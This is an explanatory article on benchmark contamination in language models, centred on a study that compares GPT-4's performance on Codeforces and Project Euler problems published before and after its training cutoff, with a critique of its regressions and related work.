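# Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time: detecting benchmark leakage from training cutoffs

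## Benchmark contamination and the design of the cutoff experiment

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the internet. Most benchmarks are also on the internet, so a model may train on the questions, and sometimes the answers, before anyone tests it. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. It makes a high score ambiguous, because the model may be good at that kind of problem or may just have seen these questions before.

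In October 2023, five researchers, most of them at Abacus.AI, proposed a way to look for contamination without access to the training data. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) compared how models did on problems published before and after their training cutoffs, using two websites that had published programming and mathematics problems for more than a decade. A training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, a model's training data contains little or no material. The preprint reported results only for OpenAI's GPT models. A version titled *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* appeared at the NeurIPS 2023 workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", and the final paper, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, appeared at ICLR 2024 with models from Google and Meta added.

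### Contamination and memorization

The study distinguishes contamination from memorization. Contamination is a model's exposure during training to the examples it is later tested on, or to near copies of them. Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce training examples exactly or almost exactly. A model cannot memorize a test item without exposure to it, but it can be trained on a problem once and retain nothing that anyone could extract.

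Contamination can inflate a benchmark score when a model recites memorized solutions, but it can also do so without recitation. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) further trained Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, on copies of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points, both on those questions and on the half the model had not trained on. Reworded copies worked about as well as exact ones. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned patterns specific to MuSR and little else, but the comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scores so close to chance on that benchmark.

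### Why direct checks fall short

The obvious way to check for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions, but most people can't. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that in older machine learning practice, whoever designed an evaluation generally specified both the training set and the test set. Now developers assemble the training data and often keep it private, while other people write the tests and often publish them. Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers and found that four came with open training data and five with published figures on overlap. The other 21 developers had released too little for anyone to judge the overlap.

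GPT-4 was one of the five models with published figures, but outsiders cannot verify them. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to describe how it had built the training dataset, citing competition and safety.

Developers who search their training data for benchmark questions usually look for matching strings. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), OpenAI looked for shared runs of 8 words or word pieces when it checked GPT-2, and of 13 for GPT-3. For GPT-4, it removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character stretches from each test question, and flagged the question if any appeared in the training data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called this method brittle in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* because it would miss a copy with the names and numbers changed.

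Spiesberger and colleagues later searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's main training data, and all the data from its later training stages, for items that match a test question in substance but not in wording. They found at least one for 76% of the Codeforces problems in their test set. GPT-4's string-matching method caught 6.5% of these pairs, and all the methods they tried on Codeforces together caught 10.9%. However, they also counted training texts that pose a more general problem or supply the key idea, so the 76% is not the share of problems that leaked. Many people would not call some of the items that string matching missed copies.

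Benchmark designers have also tried to keep their questions out of training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, has a canary string in every file, a unique run of characters that lets developers find and discard any document containing it. OpenAI nevertheless disclosed in a footnote that portions of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training set, and it left the benchmark out of its reported results. A canary string works only if developers know about it and filter for it, and Roberts and colleagues point out that nobody can make them do so. Copies of the tasks can also circulate without the string.

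Some evidence suggests that more than a few stray lines leaked. According to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4 can reproduce the BIG-bench string, and GPT-4-base recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 tasks. The recalled code is stronger evidence of a leak than the string, which web pages can quote without including the tasks.

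The remaining option is to test the model itself, for instance by giving it a dataset's name and the opening of an item and checking whether it completes the rest. Zhang and colleagues regard these tests as useful sanity checks, but some detect only items that occur often enough in training, and a developer could train a model not to reveal what it has seen.

### Two observations from 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and said that the vast majority of its training data ended in September 2021. That March, the engineer Horace He posted on Twitter that he had tested the model on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones.

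If old and new problems were equally easy for the model, and it solved ten of the twenty, the chance that all ten would be old is 1 in 184,756, so luck does not explain such a split. But the newer problems might be harder or worded differently, and twenty easy problems are weak evidence for any claim about the site as a whole.

Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the window. In their own trial GPT-4 could regularly solve easy Codeforces problems from before September 5, 2021, and none from after September 12. They gave no counts. Still, contest problems are unlikely to change much in a week, so a jump at that point is difficult to put down to a slow drift in style. They also found that GPT-4, given only the title of a problem, would produce a link to the contest it came from. (It got the round number wrong by one.)

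None of this undermines OpenAI's published Codeforces result. Zhang and colleagues write that OpenAI had reported state-of-the-art performance on Codeforces, but the GPT-4 report lists a rating of 392, below the 5th percentile of human contestants. AI Snake Oil attributes the low rating to OpenAI's use of recent problems.

Chris Cundy made a similar observation about Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, in a 2023 post titled "GPT-4 memorizes Project Euler numerical solutions". Roberts and colleagues cite He and Cundy as their starting point and set out to do the same at scale.

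### From artificial to natural experiment

The cleanest way to measure how exposure to a benchmark affects a model's score is to control the exposure. Earlier researchers did this by randomly splitting a dataset, training a model on one part, and comparing its results on the two parts. Because the split is random, exposure should be the only difference between them. This method requires researchers to train the model themselves, and nobody outside OpenAI can train GPT-4 with half of Codeforces removed.

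In the slides for their ICLR talk, Roberts and colleagues call this the "artificial" experiment and contrast it with their "natural" one. In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than the researcher decide which cases are exposed to a cause. Here, exposure depends on when a problem was published. OpenAI stopped gathering most of its training data in September 2021, but Codeforces kept publishing problems, so the model has probably seen the older problems and probably has not seen the newer ones. This method works on a finished commercial model that the researcher can only query. However, because exposure is not randomly assigned, older problems may differ from newer ones in ways unrelated to exposure.

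The comparison also needs what the paper calls a longitudinal benchmark, in which problems of one kind are published steadily over years, with many on each side of the cutoff. Most benchmarks are released all at once, so they fall entirely on one side of any given cutoff, and comparing an old benchmark with a new one would mix the effect of the cutoff with every other difference between the two. The problems must be short enough to fit in a prompt, and a computer must be able to mark the answers.

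The experiment also considers how often each problem appears in public code repositories, where programmers repeatedly copy well-known problems with their solutions. If these copies are what helps the model, it should do best on the most-copied problems among those from before the cutoff, while the number of copies should make no difference for problems from after it. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* tests this with a regression that also accounts for difficulty. This is a stricter test than looking for a drop in performance after the cutoff, because if problems simply got harder over the years, performance would drop without showing this pattern.

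### The two sites

Codeforces has run programming contests since 2010. Each contest has a few problems, and contestants submit programs that the site runs against test cases, each an input paired with its correct output. A few simple "public" cases appear with the problem. The "private" cases stay secret during the contest and are published online afterwards with the contestants' solutions, so the answers could easily end up in the training data of a model trained on web text.

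Existing collections of Codeforces problems had few or none from after September 2021, so *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* uses a new collection that runs up to a contest of June 6, 2023. It excludes problems for which no test cases were found, problems in which the program must exchange messages with the server, and problems that had no English version or existed only as a PDF. It also excludes special events such as private contests, April Fools' rounds and a competition in the quantum programming language Q#. The final collection has 6,693 problems from before the GPT cutoff and 1,378 from after it.

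They also removed any test case whose text ended in "...", because the site often abridges long inputs and outputs that way. Contests use very large inputs to catch programs that are correct but too slow, and with many of those inputs gone, slow programs can pass. The paper includes GPT-4's program for "Interesting Sections", a post-cutoff problem with a high difficulty score of 2,800. The program is a plain double loop over every possible interval, and it passed every test case in the collection.

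Project Euler has published mathematical problems since 2001. The answer is usually a single number, and the site expects people to write a program to find it. There are no test cases and no official public solutions, so the authors took their answer key from a public GitHub repository, and left out the few recent problems that it did not cover. Their set runs to problem 845, from May 2023, with 765 problems before the cutoff and 72 after it. (The prose of the ICLR paper has 73; its regression tables and the talk slides have 72.)

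For Codeforces problems, the model writes a program, which the authors then run, but for Project Euler problems it has to state the answer without a program to compute it. Some of the early puzzles can be solved with ordinary arithmetic, such as the first, which is to find the sum of all multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000. For most of the others, a correct answer given without a program strongly suggests that the model recalled it.

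### What the authors measured

The main measure is the pass rate, the share of a problem's test cases that the model's answer passes. For a problem $p$ with $n_p$ test cases,

$$\text{pass rate}(p) = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{i=1}^{n_p}\mathbb{1}\big[\lambda(\mathrm{LLM}(p)) = y_i\big],$$

where $\mathrm{LLM}(p)$ is the program the model wrote, $\lambda$ means running it on the input of case $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct output. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On Project Euler there is nothing to run and only one case, so the pass rate is either 0 or 1. The authors drew one answer per problem from each model.

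Many coding benchmarks give credit only when a program passes every test case. Roberts and colleagues instead used the share of test cases passed, because some Codeforces problems have more than 500 cases and all-or-nothing scoring would give a program that fails only a few the same score as one that fails them all. However, an incorrect program can also earn credit under their measure, most easily when the only possible outputs are "YES" and "NO".

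GitHub Presence is a proxy for how often a problem occurs in the training data. Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time computes it by searching all public GitHub repositories that mention Codeforces or Project Euler and counting every match to the problem's title or ID, allowing for several ways of writing them. Repeated mentions within a repository all count, since one large repository may hold many solutions to the same problem. The repositories were collected in July 2023 for Codeforces and September 2023 for Project Euler, about two years after the GPT cutoff, so the counts only approximate what OpenAI could have gathered in 2021.

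Difficulty comes from the sites' own scores, which go up to 3,500 on Codeforces and from 5 to 100 on Project Euler.

Two further measures test directly for memorization. In title reproduction, the model is given the name of the site and a problem's ID and must supply the title. An ID carries almost no information about a title, so the model has to rely mostly on memory. In tag reproduction, which exists only for Codeforces, the model is given the title and ID and must list the labels that the site attaches to the problem. Problem 500A, for example, has the tags "dfs and similar", "graphs", "implementation" and "*1000", which is its difficulty. This is a less strict test of memorization, because a model could guess some tags from a descriptive title. Both measures are scored word by word, so a partly correct title earns partial credit.

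### The models

The main results come from three models. OpenAI's gpt-4-0314 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 both have a September 2021 cutoff. Roberts and colleagues ran the third, Google's code-bison@001, on Codeforces. Google had not published a cutoff for it, so they assumed February 2023, the cutoff of two sibling models released within weeks of it, text-bison@001 and chat-bison@001. Because this cutoff is so late, 7,807 Codeforces problems fall before it and only 217 after.

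"Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time" also tests OpenAI's older text-davinci-002 and Meta's CodeLlama-34b-Instruct, the latter on about 3,400 randomly selected Codeforces problems. Both had pass rates under 1% even on problems from before the cutoff, which left almost no room for a decline afterwards, so the main analysis excludes them.

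## The statistical test and what it found on Codeforces and Project Euler

To separate contamination from a rise in difficulty, Roberts and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a model's success on a problem from the problem's difficulty and its GitHub Presence. They write it in the shorthand of statistical software:

$$\text{DV} \sim (\text{Difficulty} + \text{GitHub Presence}) \cdot \text{postCutoff}$$

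DV, the dependent variable, is the outcome to predict, which is the pass rate, title reproduction or tag reproduction. The variable postCutoff is 1 for problems published after the model's training cutoff and 0 for the rest. Multiplying difficulty and popularity by postCutoff lets them have different effects before and after the cutoff.

### How the regression works

For the pass rate, the outcome is a count: on problem $p$, the model's answer passes some number of the $n_p$ test cases. A binomial regression treats these as $n_p$ separate tries with the same chance of success, $\pi_p$, and ties that chance to the problem's difficulty $D_p$ and GitHub Presence $G_p$:

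$$\ln\frac{\pi_p}{1-\pi_p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln D_p + \beta_2 \ln G_p$$

The published tables give separate coefficients for pre-cutoff and post-cutoff problems. For titles and tags, the model either reproduces a given word or doesn't, so the authors used logistic regression, which has the same right-hand side but treats each word as a single trial.

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. A pass rate of 37% means odds of 0.37/0.63, or 0.59. Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when the predictor rises by one unit. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Because both predictors are on a natural log scale, a one-unit rise in GitHub Presence means about 2.7 times as many mentions.

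An odds ratio of 1.352 means that the odds of passing are 35.2% higher, which would raise a pass rate of 30% to about 37%. The paper once misreads this ratio as a 35.2% increase in the outcome, which would raise the same pass rate to about 41%.

### When the authors conclude contamination

In the slides for their ICLR talk, Roberts and colleagues turn their prediction about much-copied problems into a rule that the pass rate must rise with GitHub Presence for problems released before the cutoff and show no association with it for problems released afterwards. To conclude definitively that contamination has occurred, they also want a statistically significant difference between the coefficients for the two groups.

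The rule does not use the average pass rate, so a model could do much worse on post-cutoff problems and still not meet it. The requirement that the coefficients differ significantly matters because a small sample can easily miss an association that exists. Without that requirement, having too few post-cutoff problems would make a finding of contamination more likely.

### Codeforces

GPT-4's average pass rate on Codeforces fell from 37% before the training cutoff to 16% after it, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 27% to 13%. Both models date from early 2023. By June 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) was examining reports that language models outperformed elite humans at competitive programming.

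The table gives the odds ratios for GitHub Presence on both sites, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Site and model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, GPT-4 | 1.044 (1.038 to 1.050) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| Codeforces, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.023 (1.017 to 1.030) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| Codeforces, code-bison | 1.033 (1.027 to 1.040) | 1.023 (0.978 to 1.071) |
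| Project Euler, GPT-4 | 1.476 (1.127 to 1.947) | no estimate possible |
| Project Euler, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.274 (0.954 to 1.714) | no estimate possible |

GPT-4's results on Codeforces meet every condition of the rule. Popularity predicts success before the cutoff but not after it, and the two intervals are far apart.

GPT-3.5-Turbo shows no clear difference between problems from before and after its cutoff. The intervals overlap, and on the log scale the two coefficients differ by only about one standard error. The post-cutoff association is also close to significant (p = 0.081). Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo may have seen more post-cutoff problems than GPT-4 did, perhaps during fine-tuning. That is possible, but popular problems might also be a little easier than their difficulty scores imply, in which case contamination would not explain all of the pre-cutoff association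 either.

The data for code-bison are inconclusive. There are only 217 post-cutoff problems, so the post-cutoff interval is wide enough to contain the entire pre-cutoff interval.

The authors narrowed their claim between versions. In the October 2023 preprint, Roberts and colleagues concluded that both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had likely been exposed to the two sites, while the corresponding sentence in the ICLR paper names only GPT-4. The tables support the narrower claim. (The ICLR prose still has some percentages from the preprint, such as 4.5% where the new table gives 4.4%.)

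### How much of the drop popularity explains

The association for GPT-4 is clear but small. If two pre-cutoff problems are equally difficult but one has about 150 times as many GitHub mentions, a difference of five log units, GPT-4's odds of passing a test case are $1.044^5 = 1.24$ times as high on the more popular problem. If it passes 30% of test cases on the obscure problem, the formula predicts about 35% on the popular one.

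The fall from 37% to 16% cuts the odds to about a third. Popularity can't account for all of that, because GPT-4's odds would not quite double even across the full range of GitHub Presence in the study's plots, from 0 to 15 log units.

Contamination could still explain more than a small part of the drop. Codeforces publishes contestants' solutions, so a problem that nobody copied to GitHub may be in the training data anyway. Contamination that helped popular and obscure problems equally would not affect the GitHub coefficient. The number of GitHub mentions is also a crude estimate of how often a model saw a problem, which tends to make the association look weaker than it is. But a change in the problems could also produce a drop unrelated to popularity, and the regression cannot separate the two explanations.

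Difficulty has a much larger effect than popularity. Doubling a problem's difficulty score multiplied GPT-4's odds of success by about 0.18 before the cutoff and about 0.33 after it. The authors take the effect of difficulty after the cutoff as evidence that the models were not just reciting, since the models, like people, did worse on harder problems.

Difficulty had a weaker effect after the cutoff because GPT-4's pass rate fell mostly on the easier problems. For a problem with about 150 mentions and a difficulty of 1,150, the fitted formula gives a pass rate of about 55% before the cutoff and 33% after. At a difficulty of 2,600, it gives 14% before and 12% after. The pass rate on hard problems could not fall much because GPT-4 was already failing most of their test cases before the cutoff.

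### Public and private test cases

"Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time" repeats the Codeforces analysis separately for the public and private test cases. GPT-4's odds ratios for GitHub Presence were nearly the same on both sets. They were 1.043 before the cutoff and 0.998 after it on public cases, and 1.044 and 0.997 on private cases. However, the intervals before and after the cutoff do not overlap only for GPT-4 on the private cases.

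Surprisingly, after the cutoff, the models passed a larger share of the private cases than of the public ones. Public cases should normally be easier, since they are usually simple examples and the model sees them in its prompt. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the post-cutoff public cases were harder because they were longer. The median public input grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it, while the median private input grew from 21 to 27.

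A likely reason for the longer inputs is that many newer Codeforces problems put a batch of small cases into one input, and a program has to get every case right to pass. In the paper's appendix, eight of the 16 sample programs for post-cutoff problems treat the input as a batch, compared with none of the 16 for pre-cutoff problems. These samples are small, but batching would make the public examples harder to pass whether or not the model had seen the problem before.

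The collection has at least one private case for 6,155 of the 6,693 pre-cutoff problems but for only 811 of the 1,378 post-cutoff problems. The authors discarded inputs that the site had abridged for length, so the private cases that remain for newer problems are probably the short ones.

### Project Euler

On Project Euler, where the model had to state the answer without a program to compute it, popularity had a much stronger association with success. GPT-4's odds ratio of 1.476 (p = 0.005) means that five log units multiply the odds by about seven, raising a 10% chance of a correct answer to about 44%. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that puts this multiplier between a little under 2 and about 28. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the odds ratio was 1.274, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.100).

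Neither model solved any of the 72 post-cutoff problems, so the regression table gives an odds ratio of 1.000 with an interval from zero to infinity. In their slides, Roberts and colleagues count this as no association "by default" and list Project Euler as a likely case of contamination in GPT-4. But a model that fails every problem cannot do better on the popular ones, so these results don't show that popularity stopped mattering at the cutoff.

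The better evidence of memorization is that the models solved any of the harder problems at all. A typical Project Euler answer is a long number that takes a computer many steps to find. A 2023 chatbot that replied at once had no way to carry out those steps, and the chance of guessing a particular ten-digit number is about one in nine billion. The authors say in their slides that they are "fairly sure memorization did occur" because the pass rate is above zero. This argument doesn't apply to the easiest problems and is weaker for newer models that reason at length before they answer.

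*GPT 4 ChatGPT Project Euler*, an informal project on GitHub, gives a more direct illustration. Its author changed the wording of some Project Euler problems and gave them to ChatGPT. In some cases ChatGPT wrote a program that correctly solved the changed problem but stated the answer to the original, which suggests it had recalled that answer rather than calculated it. In others it ignored the change and wrote a working program for the original problem.

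### Recall of titles and tags

Title and tag reproduction were supposed to detect memorization more directly, and their results are harder to interpret.

GitHub Presence had no significant association with title reproduction for either GPT model, on either site, before or after the cutoff. On Codeforces, GPT-4's odds ratio was 1.010 before the cutoff and 1.005 after. GPT-4's recall of titles barely fell after the cutoff, though it should have dropped sharply if it came from memorized web pages. For a problem of medium difficulty, the fitted coefficients imply that GPT-4 reproduced a little over a quarter of the words in a pre-cutoff title and about a quarter in a post-cutoff title.

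Some title words are easy to guess. Codeforces often splits a problem into two versions, with IDs such as 1227D1 and 1774F2, whose titles end in "(easy version)" and "(hard version)" respectively. Such guesses can't account for every correct word, but they make title reproduction a less reliable test of memory.

On tag recall, the paper's text reports that GPT models did worse on problems with more GitHub mentions. In the tables, this is true only of GPT-3.5-Turbo before the cutoff, and the effect is small (odds ratio 0.959). GPT-4's odds ratio of 0.991 is not significant. The much larger effects in the same passage, such as a 56.9% decrease for GPT-4 before the cutoff and 17.4% after it, are the coefficients for difficulty. The passage also says difficulty had no association with tag recall after the cutoff, but the tables show a significant association for both models.

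GPT-4's tag recall fell at the cutoff. The coefficients imply that it reproduced roughly a third of the tag words for pre-cutoff problems and a fifth for post-cutoff ones, as one would expect if it had memorized some of the tags. However, the newer problems have more tag words each, about 4.7 compared with 3.7, which may explain part of the fall.

### A stricter measure of the same drop

Two months after the preprint, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, reported a far steeper fall. They asked GPT-4 for C++ programs and submitted them to Codeforces, which accepts a program only if it passes every test within the time and memory limits. The table shows the share of problems for which Codeforces accepted GPT-4's single answer. For the newer problems, it also shows the share for which Codeforces accepted at least one of five answers.

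| Difficulty score | One answer, to September 2021 | One answer, from October 2021 | One of five answers, from October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 to 1,100 | 81.42% | 11.73% | 20.09% |
| 1,200 to 1,600 | 43.72% | 0.00% | 3.06% |
| 1,700 to 2,400 | 11.41% | 0.00% | 0.88% |

On the easiest problems, the odds of success fell by a factor of about 33, compared with a factor of three in the study by Roberts and colleagues. Most of the difference probably comes from the scoring. On "Arranging Crystal Balls", a post-cutoff problem with the maximum difficulty of 3,500, GPT-4 wrote an incorrect program that passed 6.2% of the collected test cases. Roberts and colleagues counted that 6.2% toward the average, while Codeforces would have rejected the program. They also had no access to the very long inputs needed to detect slow programs.

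The two studies also used different models and problems. Huang and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, which is newer than gpt-4-0314 but has the same September 2021 cutoff. They tested 4,957 problems, left out any with a difficulty above 2,400, and included contests up to November 2023. So a pass rate of 16% in one study does not contradict an acceptance rate of zero on medium problems in the other.

Huang and colleagues did not count GitHub mentions, so their main result compares only older and newer problems. Among GPT-4's programs that Codeforces rejected, the share that gave a wrong answer on the first test rose from 49% for problems from 2010 to 77% for 2020 and 91% for 2022. They suggest that the model had trouble understanding problems it had not seen, but the rise from 49% to 77% was on problems from before the cutoff. The first test usually contains the public example, so the gradual move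 to batched inputs may explain some of the increase.

Three further comparisons by Huang and colleagues make it harder to attribute the whole drop to changes in the problems. In one, they ran DeepSeek-Coder, an open model specialized in code, on the same easy problems. For problems from January 2020 to September 2021, Codeforces accepted 73.19% of GPT-4's programs and 22.67% of DeepSeek-Coder's. For problems from the next two years, the figures were 11.53% and 12.50%. Harder problems should lower both models' acceptance rates, but GPT-4 lost its entire lead. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4 because DeepSeek-Coder came out later and had probably trained on some of the newer problems.

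They also fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder and Meta's CodeLlama on about 7,000 pre-2017 contest problems with their solutions. This exposure, which the researchers controlled, greatly raised both models' scores on Codeforces problems from before 2017, many of which were in the fine-tuning data, but did not improve their scores on recent ones.

The most informative comparison is with GPT-4-turbo, a later OpenAI model with an April 2023 cutoff. It did slightly worse than GPT-4 on easy problems published before GPT-4's September 2021 cutoff, but better on those published between the two cutoffs. Both did poorly on those published after April 2023, with GPT-4-turbo slightly ahead. Because both models faced the same problems, a change in difficulty or style would not explain why GPT-4-turbo overtook GPT-4 on the problems that only its training data could include.

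## What the before-and-after comparison assumes, and where it can fail

Roberts and colleagues could not choose which problems GPT-4 trained on, so their conclusion rests on assumptions that a randomized experiment would not need. Depending on which assumption is wrong, a drop in performance after the cutoff can appear without contamination, or contamination can leave no drop.

### Comparable problems

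If Codeforces problems changed around September 2021, GPT-4's pass rate might have fallen even without contamination. To check, Roberts and colleagues compared the mix of difficulty scores before and after the cutoff. They split the scores into four groups at the quartiles and ran a chi-squared test, which measures how far observed counts lie from expected ones. The statistic was 0.073 (p = 0.995), and they concluded that the mix had not shifted significantly.

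This test seems to contain a mistake. It needs counts, but the paper's appendix describes "normalized" counts, which are proportions. Let $o_i$ be the share of post-cutoff problems in group $i$, $e_i$ the share of pre-cutoff problems, and $n$ the number of post-cutoff problems. The correct statistic is

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{(n o_i-n e_i)^2}{n e_i}=n\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{(o_i-e_i)^2}{e_i}$$

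If 0.073 is only the sum on the right, it still has to be multiplied by the 1,378 post-cutoff problems:

$$1{,}378\times 0.073\approx 101$$

With four groups there are three degrees of freedom, so a value above 16.3 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. On this reading, the difficulty mix changed.

The recalculation assumes that the paper used proportions rather than counts, which its description suggests but does not confirm. The size of the reported results also suggests proportions. With counts, the statistic would average about 3 even if nothing had changed, and it would fall as low as 0.073 only about once in 200 times. The reported statistic for Codeforces tags is 0.006, which would be practically impossible with counts across dozens of tags. The recalculation also treats the pre-cutoff shares as exact. Allowing for their sampling error lowers the result from 101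 to roughly 83, still far above the threshold.

The correction does not change the conclusions of the other two tests. Project Euler's statistic of 0.027 becomes about 1.9 with 72 problems, well short of significance. The tag statistic becomes at most about 39, which is unremarkable for that many categories.

The shift in difficulty is also too small to explain the drop. The statistic of 0.073 doesn't show whether the problems got harder or easier, but it would fit, for example, a change in which the hardest group grew from 25% to about 35% of problems and the easiest shrank to about 15%. By the fitted pre-cutoff formula, that change would lower GPT-4's average pass rate by about five points, but the rate fell by 21. The regression also controls for difficulty.

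The before-and-after comparison can't control for changes that the difficulty score misses. The score reflects how human contestants did, and a new input format might be harder for a model than for people. Some scores may also be missing. The appendix lists "Scissors and Tape", which involves cutting up one polygon to make another, with a difficulty of 0, while much simpler problems have 800.

In their ICLR slides, Roberts and colleagues concede that the data "certainly" shifted over time and that the many shifts on Codeforces are hard to separate, but argue that the effect on GPT-4 is large enough to suggest a robust conclusion. This argument is fair for the drop in pass rate but weaker for the GitHub association, which is small.

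A better defence is to compare models with different cutoffs, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4-turbo. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) applies the same idea to forecasting questions, using the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast. GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at its cutoff of September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff of January 2025. Human forecasters on Metaculus had similar errors in the two periods, 0.232 and 0.243. A general change in the questions would not make each model's error jump at its own cutoff. Forecasting is a favourable case for this method, though, because a model that has read the news may already know the outcome.

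### What GitHub mentions measure

GitHub Presence might reflect whether a problem is a standard textbook one rather than whether the model was exposed to it. People like to post such problems, and a model can solve them without having seen them. Difficulty scores would only partly correct for this.

If popular problems were easier for GPT-4 for some reason other than exposure, they should have stayed easier after the cutoff. But GPT-4's post-cutoff odds ratio was 1.000, which means there was no association between a problem's popularity and GPT-4's success on it.

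However, the check is weaker than it looks, because the number of mentions a post-cutoff problem has depends heavily on its age. Roberts and colleagues collected the Codeforces repositories in July 2023, when the newest problems were about a month old and the oldest were 13 years old. An unpopular problem from late 2021 could easily have more mentions than a popular one from May 2023. This noise flattens the regression slope, so popularity might still matter after the cutoff without the regression detecting it.

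Noise would have to make up about two thirds of the variation in the logged counts to shrink a true odds ratio of 1.044 to 1.014, the top of GPT-4's post-cutoff interval. That seems like a lot, but the argument depends on the interval being as narrow as it is in the table.

The counts have other errors, both before and after the cutoff. Some titles, such as "Cypher" and "Garland", are ordinary words that can match unrelated text. Roberts and colleagues also point out that people may post solutions without the problems they solve, and a search for titles and IDs can miss these posts.

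### Test cases that pass or fail together

The binomial regression treats every test case as a separate trial. But a correct program passes all of a problem's cases and a program with a basic error fails most of them, so twenty test cases for one problem provide much less information than twenty problems with one case each. Problems with hundreds of cases also dominate the fit. For this reason, *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) treats all the results from one test item as a single joint outcome.

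The published tables allow a rough check on how much this matters. Deviance measures how far results are from a fitted model's predictions, and it would be roughly one per problem if test cases were independent. It can't exceed twice the absolute value of the log-likelihood. For GPT-4, that absolute value is 61,572 across 6,693 pre-cutoff problems and 3,358 across 1,378 post-cutoff problems, so the deviance is at most 18.4 per problem before the cutoff and 4.9 after it. The pre-cutoff deviance is also at least about 12 per problem, unless problems typically had more than 500 test cases, so the test cases are clearly not independent.

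The usual correction multiplies each standard error by the square root of the deviance per problem. The table shows GPT-4's results after this correction, assuming the highest possible deviance.

| GPT-4 on Codeforces | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Interval before the cutoff | 1.038 to 1.050 | about 1.02 to 1.07 |
| Interval after the cutoff | 0.986 to 1.014 | about 0.97 to 1.03 |
| Difference between the log coefficients | 5.6 standard errors | about 2.1 standard errors |

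The pre-cutoff association remains clearly significant, but the difference between the two periods, which the paper's rule requires, is now only just significant. The wider post-cutoff interval also makes noise in the GitHub counts a more serious problem, because noise amounting to less than 30% of the variation would be enough to hide a true odds ratio of 1.044.

This correction is crude and could be too large or too small. Roberts and colleagues put their raw results online, so anyone can refit the regression with standard errors that treat each problem as one unit. The title and tag regressions need the same treatment. The one for pre-cutoff Codeforces titles counts 18,446 words as separate observations, although they come from fewer than 7,000 problems.

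### How sharp a cutoff is

A model's training data doesn't include everything from before its stated cutoff and can include some data from after it. As Roberts and colleagues note, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of later data.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured when a model's knowledge of a source ends. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and calculated each model's perplexity on them, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. The month with the lowest perplexity, whose versions the model knows best, is its "effective cutoff". The RedPajama models were trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet their effective cutoff was in 2019.

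Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the training data. New web crawls contain a lot of old text, and the filters that should remove duplicates miss near copies, so old versions of a page can outnumber the new one. One model, FalconRW, was trained on no pages from wikipedia.org, but it still matched Wikipedia's versions from about January 2020 most closely because its training data included copies from other sites.

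Contest problems are less exposed to this than Wikipedia pages because they rarely change after they appear. In this respect they are more like news articles. When Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on *New York Times* articles, perplexity rose in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. Still, copies of old problems have had years to accumulate, so a model may have learned those problems much better than ones published just before its cutoff.

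Stated cutoff dates can also be wrong by many months. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on dated facts and found that its reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, nearly a year before the declared cutoff. When asked, the model gave its cutoff as September 2021. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may instead run a few months past the stated date, and recommends using the release date as a strict upper bound.

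A newer model may have trained on material published after its stated cutoff. The cutoff usually refers to pre-training, when the model learns from a huge body of text, but developers then post-train it on smaller, selected data, often much later. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), which tested the model on the physics olympiad of July 2025, warns that the model's post-training data could include that olympiad.

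Few developers give a date for each stage of training. *Vibenix* (2026) names Anthropic as the only provider with a published post-training cutoff, which was July 2025 for a model whose general cutoff was February 2025.

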